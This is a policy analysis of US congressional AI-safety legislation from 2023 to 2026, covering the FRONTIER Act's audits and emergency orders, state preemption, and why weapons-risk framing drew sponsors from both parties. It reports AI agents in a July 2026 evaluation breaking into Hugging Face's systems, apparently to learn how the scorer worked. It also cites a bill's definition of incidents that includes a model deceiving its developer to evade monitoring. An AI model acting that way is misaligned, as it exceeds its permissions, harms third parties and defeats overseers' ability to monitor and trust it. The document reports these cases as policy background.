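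Developers would have to report some events well below that level. A "critical safety incident" includes the theft of a model's weights and any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone was hurt, as well as some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so regulators would have to decide how serious a failure must be before a company must report it.

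The FRONTIER Act covers only foundation models, which it defines as trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It would not cover a specialized biology model, however much computation the developer used, while Romney's bill could have covered a very large one. The act is clearer than Romney's bill about modified models, because it adds the computation used for later changes to that used in the original training.

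#### Who checks the companies

The duties increase with the size of the developer. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish and follow a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire an independent verification organization to assess whether its precautions were good enough. These organizations would be private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department.

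Licensed private bodies are a third option for who does the testing, after the government auditors discussed in the Senate and Cantwell's national laboratories. They could probably recruit engineers faster than an agency, but like accounting firms, they would be paid by the companies they assess. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, and a body could lose its license if models it had approved prove inadequately protected. The bill also gives licensed bodies immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

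These bodies would apply a more permissive standard than the phrase "catastrophic risk" suggests. A developer passes if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model with a real chance of helping someone start an epidemic could pass if the assessor expected it to speed up medicine enough. This may be the right way to compare policies, but a private assessor would have to put a value on both cures and mass death.

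#### The emergency order

If one of these organizations concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company, with or without a referral.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect on delivery. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from that request to decide. The order would expire after 45 days at most. If both sides used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order.

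A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it as often as necessary with a new finding each time. The company could not ask a federal court in Washington to overturn an order until it was final, unless the company claimed the law itself was unconstitutional. A model could therefore be off the market for a month and a half before a judge considered whether the facts justified its removal. Anyone who broke an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, ten times the maximum daily fine in Romney's bill, and deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

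The word "imminent" limits this power less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Under a literal reading, a model released today could pose an imminent risk of an attack that would take two years to prepare. Courts might read the phrase more narrowly, but the sponsors should have specified whether the risk or the harm must be imminent.

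The bill also restrains the government by making these emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other restriction made on that ground. The informal restrictions of June 2026 would be much harder to repeat, although an administration could try to justify them on other grounds, such as export control.

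#### State laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as the laws it is aimed at. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. Roll Call reports that preemption would last three years, but the July text sets no end date.

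The sponsors presented preemption as a benefit. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promises a national standard in place of a "patchwork" of state rules. Trahan said at a September event that the bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus", but that it should "just be the start". Preemption made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. The FRONTIER Act still shows that members of both parties could agree on a detailed text that combined preemption, binding duties and a power to stop a model. But it had only a handful of sponsors and no committee vote, so it doesn't show that a majority of either party would accept those terms.

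### How the summer's incidents changed the debate

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The agents were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, not responding to a terrorist's request for help.

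The weapons frame is about a person who wants to cause harm and a model that makes it easier. The Hugging Face attack had no such person, so a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen would not have caught the problem. A test of hacking ability might have shown that the agents could carry out the attack, but not necessarily that they would do so without permission.

Three proposals from July to September followed the new concern:

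- The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of advanced AI to keep a way to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced on September 9, would have NIST develop ways to find, track and control AI agents.
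- Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities or could dominate people.

The Kill Switch and Stop Rogue AI proposals each had sponsors from both parties, so bipartisan support was not limited to proposals about biological or nuclear weapons. The Stop Rogue AI Act is the least demanding for companies because it begins with federal guidelines. Sanders and Casar's proposed ban would go much further than anything in the Senate talks and had no Republican sponsor when they announced it.

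Josh Hawley told Altman that a Senate subcommittee he led was investigating the Hugging Face attack, and Richard Blumenthal wrote to ask for information. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a new federal regulator like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by the Hindustan Times, said Coxon's warning was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had given a similar warning at a Senate hearing in July 2023, but only a few senators took part, and no comparable incident had yet made the danger concrete.

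This shift both helped and complicated the Senate bill. Alarm about rogue agents created pressure to pass something, and Cruz and Klobuchar had a bill in progress. But they described it as a bill about biological and nuclear threats, while many colleagues were worried about cyberattacks and loss of control. A duty to prevent "catastrophic risks" might also cover those dangers, depending on a definition the negotiators never published. Including them would make the bill a better response to the Hugging Face attack but give members more to disagree about. Cantwell was already asking for tests of cyber capabilities, which is a modest addition. Testing whether a model will obey its operators is much harder, as MIRI had warned in 2024.

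### After the elections

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. They will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House, according to Rob Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an episode from the advocacy and research group 80,000 Hours. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined catastrophic risk with electricity bills and local building disputes, so the result is weak evidence of how many voters wanted a weapons bill.

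Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee and would decide whether a bill like the one she criticized gets a markup. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* summarizes the six-principle framework she released, including enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release, and mandatory incident reporting. The article predicts that preemption will become far less likely, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Trahan has drafted a separate bill that would make developers liable for some harms their AI systems cause, without displacing state law.

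Democrats will therefore be in a stronger position on testing, but they may have less to offer Republicans. In September, Republicans could hope to get a single national rule in exchange for a power to block dangerous models. If Democrats refuse preemption altogether, Republican support will depend more on how seriously members take the danger. The House sponsors will face a similar choice, because H.R. 9925 expires in early January and they will need a new bill.

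In November, Cruz still hoped for agreement on catastrophic risk and said members of both parties were already discussing it. He had earlier raised a possible markup in the lame-duck session, but now hoped for action the following year. WFTV reported that Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" covering national security, workers and consumers. A bill that broad could run into the old disputes over discrimination and state law. John Hickenlooper had a shorter list of priorities: outside evaluation, national security, and clear rules for holding companies accountable.

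The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also argues for a narrow safety bill, but because it fears that a president could use a vague power to shut down models whose political content he disliked. It wants a clear numerical threshold for government action and a court hearing before any shutdown. The FRONTIER Act has such a threshold but lets the Secretary act before a judge hears the case. Requiring a judge's approval first would protect companies better, but it would take time that officials might not have if a dangerous model was about to become public.

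Any of these bills would still face Trump's veto. Even with every Democrat in favor, an override would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that winning enough Republicans to override a veto might mean weakening the bill until it was not very useful. He suggests starting with measures that might attract much larger majorities, such as better protection of model weights against Chinese theft, or attaching AI rules to legislation that Trump would find hard to reject.

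## Why weapons risk attracted sponsors from both parties

The table groups 17 AI proposals from 2023 to 2026 by the main reason their sponsors gave. Those marked "mixed" combined weapons or national security with other concerns. The gene synthesis bills are in the weapons group because they were meant to keep dangerous pathogens from people who might misuse them, although the 2026 bill doesn't mention AI.

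| Frame | Proposal | Sponsors | Duty on AI developers? | Last stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Romney group's framework, 2024 | R, D, independent | Yes | Letter to Senate leaders |
| Weapons | S. 5616, 2024 | R, D, independent | Yes | Introduced |
| Weapons | AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, 2023 | D, R | No | Committee |
| Weapons | Gene Synthesis Safety and Security Act, 2023 | D, R | No | Committee |
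| Weapons | Securing Gene Synthesis Act, 2023 | D | No (DNA suppliers) | Committee |
| Weapons | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, 2026 | R, D | No (DNA suppliers) | Committee |
| Weapons | Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune talks, 2026 | R, D | Yes, as reported | No published text |
| Mixed | Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, 2025 | R | No | Passed House |
| Mixed | Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, 2025 | D, R | No | Passed House |
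| Mixed | AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | R, D | Yes | Committee |
| Mixed | FRONTIER Act, 2026 | R, D | Yes | Committee |
| Mixed | AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 NDAA | Not comparable | Military contractors only | Law |
| General | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | D, R | Yes | Framework only |
| General | Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2023 | D | Yes | Committee |
| General | S. 3312 (Thune–Klobuchar), 2023 | R, D | Yes | Senate calendar |
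| General | Future of AI Innovation Act | D, R | No | Cleared committee in 2024; reintroduced in 2026 |
| General | Senate AI road map, 2024 | D, R | No | Report |

Six of the seven weapons proposals had sponsors from both parties, as did four of the five general ones. With so few cases, one more weapons bill with sponsors from a single party would give the weapons group the lower share. The cases also overlap, since Amy Klobuchar had a part in three of them, and they are better-known proposals, not a random sample. These numbers are no reason to think that weapons risk attracted sponsors from both parties more often than other subjects did.

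Only the NDAA provisions became law. Of the sixteen proposals outside the NDAA, eight would have placed duties on AI developers in general, and none of those passed either chamber. Two of the other eight passed the House.

Weapons risk seems to have had more effect on how much government power Republican sponsors would accept. Five proposals in the table would have let officials keep a model off the market: the Romney group's framework and bill, the 2026 Senate talks, the FRONTIER Act, and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Only the last was a general proposal, and its Republican sponsor, Josh Hawley, was already a harsh critic of technology companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which isn't in the table, is an exception, because a Republican backed its shutdown power even though it mainly addressed loss of control.

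The main question is why weapons risk made Republicans such as Mitt Romney and Ted Cruz willing to consider a power they did not support for AI in general, more than why it drew sponsors from both parties.

### A security threat, and a familiar one

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explained how people come to see an issue as a matter of security, a process they called securitization. A speaker with authority claims that something threatens the survival of a state or community and that ordinary politics can't deal with it. If the relevant audience agrees, leaders can justify measures that people would otherwise reject. Without that agreement, the speaker has made only what the three called a "securitizing move".

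In 2023, Dario Amodei and Jeff Alstott told senators that AI might help small groups carry out attacks on a huge scale. Senator Mitt Romney was persuaded, and seven months after hearing Alstott he proposed a license for frontier models. But the committee chairs and party leaders who decided what came to a vote did not treat the danger as urgent. The closest thing to an emergency measure came in June 2026, when the Trump administration restricted some model releases without involving Congress.

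Securitization theory does not explain why the senators chose weapons. Loss of control fits the theory at least as well as weapons risk does, because people who warn about it say AI could kill everyone. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned senators about loss of control at the same hearing as Amodei, yet Romney's group left it out. Buzan and his coauthors partly allowed for this by noting that some threats are easier to invoke because people already regard them as dangerous.

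Senators could see why a new route to weapons of mass destruction would be bad without a theory of machine intelligence. Using such weapons had been a specific federal crime since 1994. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a brief for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, noted that leaders of both parties had invested heavily in biosecurity for two decades. They added that the United States had destroyed its last chemical weapon in July 2023, the same month Amodei testified.

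The government also employed people to prepare for such attacks. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) compared AI threats with terrorism and pandemics, for which federal agencies already had plans and offices. They found no mention of AI risk in the National Preparedness Report, a federal review of readiness for disasters. Adding AI to existing plans for a biological attack is a smaller step than planning from scratch for a model that escapes its developer.

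If familiarity mattered, members should have preferred to give the work to existing agencies, and they often did. The two bills that passed the House assigned tasks to the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. S. 5616 fits this pattern less well because it would have created a new office, although that office would have borrowed staff from agencies familiar with the weapons.

The familiarity of weapons risk could also make a new law seem unnecessary. President Trump argued in September 2026 that the government already had enough power over AI companies, a claim that sounds more plausible for terrorism than for a danger no agency has handled before. The parties also disagree about biosecurity. At the December 2025 House hearing, Democrats used the subject to attack the administration's health policies.

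### Avoiding bias, speech and jobs

Another explanation is that weapons risk kept AI away from subjects on which the parties already disagreed. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue ends up in. They use "subsystem shopping" to mean choosing a policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. For example, a supporter of AI testing could present it as a civil rights measure or as a defense against terrorism, and more Republicans would probably listen to the second argument.

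The researchers surveyed 129 state legislators between late 2021 and early 2022 and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found early agreement between the parties, which weakened as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party and as legislators moved from soft measures to stronger rules. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they contacted responded, and Congress may work differently. Still, the four triggers are useful for comparing the federal bills.

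Members of Congress do talk about AI along party lines. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) reports a computer analysis of 28 hearings that year, in which Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to mention discrimination, misinformation and labor. The group is a coalition funded by technology companies, and its summary gives no figures for these differences, but the pattern matches what members did with the bills.

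AI's effect on jobs divides parties abroad too. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that party families differed only modestly in how much attention they paid to the subject but greatly in what they said about it. Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to work. Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties mentioned threats in only about a third of such speeches, and opportunities in 80 to 86 percent.

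In Congress, the gap between the parties widened over time. A journalist classified 256 members by their public statements and bills for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, written around June 2026. Nearly 70 percent of Republicans appeared generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of Democrats appeared generally critical. The journalist admitted that the method was subjective. After she wrote to members to check her classifications, anxious Democratic staff persuaded her to move about a dozen members from "critical" to "mixed".

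Romney and his colleagues avoided much of this conflict by leaving bias, jobs and elections to other bills. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which was largely about bias, had only Democratic sponsors. Cruz objected to NIST's work on bias and later negotiated over biological and nuclear threats.

But avoiding divisive subjects didn't guarantee sponsors from both parties. The Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023 had nothing to do with bias or speech, yet no Republican sponsored it. This was most likely because it imposed a mandate, since Ted Budd, a Republican, backed milder guidance that year. That fits what Jacobson and colleagues say about the kind of rule a bill proposes. Tom Cotton did support a mandate in 2026, but only after Trump had moved toward one. Nor did divisive subjects always keep Republicans away. Four of them sponsored S. 3312, even though it would have required reports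 on AI used in decisions about housing, jobs and credit.

### Rivalry with China

Members of both parties mention China more readily than any other security subject. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Cotton introduced a resolution describing American dominance in AI as vital to national security. Klobuchar and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, cosponsored it. According to WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*, the resolution praised limits on China's access to advanced chips and called on the government to give American companies priority in buying those chips. Cotton and Klobuchar also led the 2026 bill on DNA screening.

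*What Washington Says About AGI*, an informal analysis on the online forum LessWrong, found the same interest in both parties. Its author had one AI model collect public statements from every member of Congress and another score them. Most members who discussed AI mentioned China, and the most conservative were more likely to discuss only China. The members most worried about risks to humanity were mostly Democrats. This evidence is weak, because the author found no substantial statements from 151 members and called the scores noisy, but it agrees with the analysis of the 2023 hearings.

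Weapons risk can appeal to someone who might not share a broader fear of AI. For example, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican in the LessWrong analysis, said that "bad guys" could use AI to create pandemics. He worried about the people using the technology, as his party has long worried about terrorists.

Sponsors presented their bills as ways to compete, and Congress accepted burdens on companies most readily when the burdens hurt China, as would be expected if rivalry with China was the main attraction. Romney's group put "American Dominance" in the title of S. 5616 after the 2024 election, and the fiscal 2026 NDAA restricted American investment in Chinese technology.

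But the argument is usually used against rules on American developers. Cruz warned in 2024 that regulation could give China the lead, and in 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same of a moratorium. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate national security with leadership in AI, they have an almost irresistible reason not to regulate. Companies also use this argument. In 2025 Amazon told the government that "technological dynamism and open markets" best served the country's security.

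Members of Congress who agree that AI is a security issue can still vote differently on how to regulate it. A senator who fears terrorists wants companies to check their models, while one who fears falling behind China may want them to release models sooner. The Romney group tried to satisfy both concerns by limiting its rules to a few very large models, but leaders who cared mainly about competing with China could still object to a 90-day review.

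### What the companies wanted

A bill on weapons risk could also cost most of the industry little. S. 5616 had a compute threshold so high that it would have exempted nearly every AI company. The developers it did cover had themselves been warning about the danger, so a senator could cite the head of Anthropic instead of an activist. The bill could still have been very expensive for a company whose model was blocked.

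The developers' support also had limits. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A month later Amodei asked the Senate to require developers to pass safety tests before release. That requirement would work much like a license if the government could refuse permission. In 2026, unnamed sources blamed disagreements with Anthropic for holding up the Senate deal. Members could use the company's warnings to justify a bill even if it did not support the text.

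Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed six hearings that Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She argues that the witnesses, most of whom represented the technology industry, shaped what senators thought AI was and which rules seemed realistic. The July 2023 hearing fits this argument only in part. Two of its three witnesses were university researchers, but the third, a company executive, gave the forecast about biological weapons.

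The Cotton–Klobuchar bill, introduced in January 2026, was still in committee in mid-November, even though many leading DNA suppliers already follow the practices it would require. This suggests that industry support was not decisive. A bill that requires little change from suppliers may attract sponsors more easily, but a committee chair still needs a reason to spend time on it.

### Advocates and congressional fellows

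In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was shaping how Congress thought about AI. The grantmaker, funded mainly by Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Federal law allows nonprofits to pay such fellows' salaries.

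Open Philanthropy had also given RAND more than $15 million that spring for work on AI and biosecurity, and had given Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) about $97 million since 2019. It had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Critics told Politico that this money drew attention to speculative disasters and away from existing problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared the result would be a licensing system that protected the biggest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the placements a conflict of interest because the funder had links to AI companies. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers said in a later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, that the network was distorting the debate in Congress.

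The people involved disputed this. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their views on long-term risk, or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows, and that rules for frontier models would cost rich companies the most. Senate offices said senators made their own decisions. However, Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity.

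This network plausibly influenced the Romney framework. In April 2023 Alstott, who worked at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people and wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He testified in September, and Romney said that the testimony of Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney proposed a license the following spring. Chaudhry and Klein's brief came out seven weeks before the framework and recommended similar measures, including tests for weapons risk and limits on releasing dangerous models openly. This does not prove that the senators copied anyone, but they had heard the idea from advocates well before they proposed it.

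The case for the fellows' influence is weaker. Politico reported that Horizon fellows worked in the Senate offices of Martin Heinrich, Rounds, Todd Young and Blumenthal, none of whom sponsored S. 5616. Blumenthal's 2023 framework didn't mention biological weapons. His spokesman would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing, so the fellow may have influenced that part of the framework. The other three senators helped write the 2024 road map, which treated CBRN threats mainly as a matter for funding and did not endorse the Romney group's license. If fellows had been pushing members toward weapons bills, these four offices should have produced some.

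Grant recipients did not all agree about the danger. Dewey Murdick, who ran CSET, which depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding, told senators that AI changed less than people feared. RAND then published a study that found no significant benefit from using AI to plan a biological attack. Funding probably gave the subject more researchers and more time before Congress than it would otherwise have had. Congress's later actions show little sign of the diversion critics feared. S. 3312, a general AI bill, cleared committee in 2024, but the weapons bill did not.

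Advocates have since succeeded mostly in the defense act. Americans for Responsible Innovation celebrated provisions on how the military and security agencies develop, use and protect AI in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Those provisions may be valuable, but they don't impose the general testing duty many advocates wanted.

### Did voters need to hear about weapons?

Polls suggest that voters in both parties supported AI rules whether or not pollsters mentioned weapons. Two surveys from 2024 make a useful comparison.

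In February the Program for Public Consultation asked people about compulsory tests for AI used in important decisions, such as those about health care, housing and jobs. The tests would check programs for privacy, security and unintended bias before release, and any that failed could not go into general use. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans favored the requirement.

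In June the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a cautious approach, asked voters to choose between two ways of developing AI. One was to proceed carefully and withhold tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The other was to move as fast as possible so that the country would be first to get extremely powerful AI. Time reported that 75 percent of respondents in each party chose the careful approach.

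The gap between the parties was 12 points in the first survey and zero in the second. Republican support was almost the same in both, but Democratic support was lower in the second. Weapons wording may therefore have removed the gap without winning over any Republicans. The comparison is only suggestive, because the organizations asked about different policies in different ways.

Later surveys also found similar worries in both parties. University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers (2026) found that 84.2 percent of Republicans and 85.2 percent of Democrats saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the two parties are equally concerned but differ on regulation. The parties split more clearly over jobs. Among employed people surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 50 percent of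 Democrats and 32 percent of Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that 66 percent of Republicans and 64 percent of Democrats preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Support softened when the pollsters mentioned that China might take the lead. Competition with China can therefore be an argument against restrictions among the public, as it can in Congress.

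Research on messaging gives little reason to lead with catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test with 1,063 people in which messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. The message about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. That message was about extinction, not a terrorist with a pathogen, so the test doesn't show how one about weapons risk would have done.

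Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages as they heard them. Engagious recommended starting with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then discussing the AI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and only then raising the danger of people using AI to cause a catastrophe. According to Engagious, this order worked with both conservatives and liberals, though focus groups are too small to measure national opinion. The order is nearly the reverse of the one Amodei used with senators in 2023.

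The most useful experiment would describe the same testing law to everyone, but randomly tell some people that it guards against biological weapons and others that it guards against bias, job losses or loss of control. Researchers could then see whether the reason changed Republican and Democratic support. None of these studies did this. Members of Congress would be better subjects than voters, though it would be hard to recruit enough of them. Without such evidence, the claim that weapons risk appealed to Republicans in Congress depends on a handful of bills and what their sponsors said.

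### The same sponsors with different bills

Two bills that John Thune and Klobuchar worked on are the nearest thing in Congress to a test of whether weapons risk made strong rules more acceptable. In 2023 they sponsored S. 3312, a general bill that expressly barred the Commerce Department from using a company's risk report to block a release. In 2026 they worked with Cruz on a bill about biological and nuclear threats that would reportedly have let the government block some models. The later bill was narrower but would reportedly have given the government more power, which is what one would expect if weapons risk had that effect.

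Any of several other changes in those three years could explain why Thune would consider a stronger bill. AI models became much more capable, and the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's warning alarmed Congress. Solender observed that cooperation between the parties is most common in Congress after a crisis, and September 2026 felt like one. Thune had also become majority leader, and the senators could offer preemption of state laws in exchange for stricter federal rules.

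Cruz's case is a little more informative because he had already tried to narrow S. 3312 toward security in 2024. His preference for security over other subjects was therefore fairly consistent, though his reasons for acting in 2026 may have been new.

Blumenthal and Hawley's proposals suggest the opposite. Their 2023 framework had no CBRN language but included a licensing requirement. Their 2025 bill listed "weaponization" as a concern but gave no express power to stop a release, though such a power could be recommended later. The sponsors were again the same, but the proposal that gave more attention to weapons had weaker immediate power. Weapons risk may have mattered most to Republicans who, unlike Hawley, were wary of regulating technology companies.

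The narrower subject didn't help the Thune–Klobuchar effort get further in the Senate either. S. 3312 reached the calendar, while the 2026 talks ended without a published text. The comparison isn't fair, because the later effort had only a few weeks before the election, but it is hard to argue that focusing on weapons risk made a bill easier to advance in the Senate.

### Was it the vehicle and the light duties?

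A skeptic could argue that the reason given for a bill hardly matters, and that Congress passes AI provisions when they require little of companies and can be added to a bill that has to pass anyway. S. 5616 and the AI provisions in the NDAA were both about security, but S. 5616 would have imposed a test on private developers and had to pass by itself. The NDAA provisions mostly bound the government and became law as part of the defense authorization bill.

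Data on enacted laws support the skeptic. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI laws and provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. About three-quarters of them, 111 in all, came from defense authorization acts. They included measures that members could vote for without fearing AI, such as a pilot program on refueling aircraft and a policy on AI tools for intelligence officers who can't write code.

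The duties were also light. The Emerging Technology Observatory found in the second part of its analysis that most of the 147 called for studies, assessments, support for research, or meetings of interested groups. Very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems. Congress has enacted at least one measure directly about AI and weapons, but it only required a review of ways to protect against biological attacks that use AI.

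These figures leave out every proposal that failed. If members offered hundreds of minor AI amendments to the defense bill and most of them failed, keeping a proposal minor and attaching it to the NDAA would look less useful for getting it passed than they do here. The 147 items also vary greatly in importance, but each counts as one, whether it is a scholarship program or a new security center.

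Some individual cases help to separate the vehicle from the burden:

- The two House-passed bills on terrorism and DNA standards put no duties on companies but weren't in the NDAA, and the Senate had not passed either. Markey and Budd's study bill was just as undemanding and never left committee.
- Preemption of state AI laws would have relieved companies of duties, yet it did not get into the fiscal 2026 NDAA. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, reported that House leaders then began looking for another bill to carry it.
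- The same NDAA included limits on private investment in Chinese technology, which are a real burden on American investors.
- The Take It Down Act, which bans the publication of nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, passed the House 409–2, according to NOTUS. It became law without a defense bill and had nothing to do with weapons.

A measure can pass without being attached to a must-pass bill, and attaching it doesn't guarantee passage. Congress has imposed burdens on private parties to counter a rival country and to address a harm with identifiable victims. AI-assisted weapons are a future danger with no identifiable victims, and a testing requirement would fall on American companies. Such a requirement is therefore harder to pass, whichever bill carries it.

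Light duties and inclusion in the defense bill explain what became law much better than weapons risk does. But they don't explain why Romney and Jerry Moran backed a bill that would have let officials prohibit the release of an AI model. The best available explanations for their support are that the threat was familiar and separate from arguments over bias and jobs.

The two readings also overlap, because a provision about weapons fits naturally into a defense bill. Romney's group was well placed to add one, since Jack Reed chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2024 and Angus King was a member. The fiscal 2025 defense authorization act still did not include their test, and a duty on private developers would normally have needed the Commerce Committee's agreement too.
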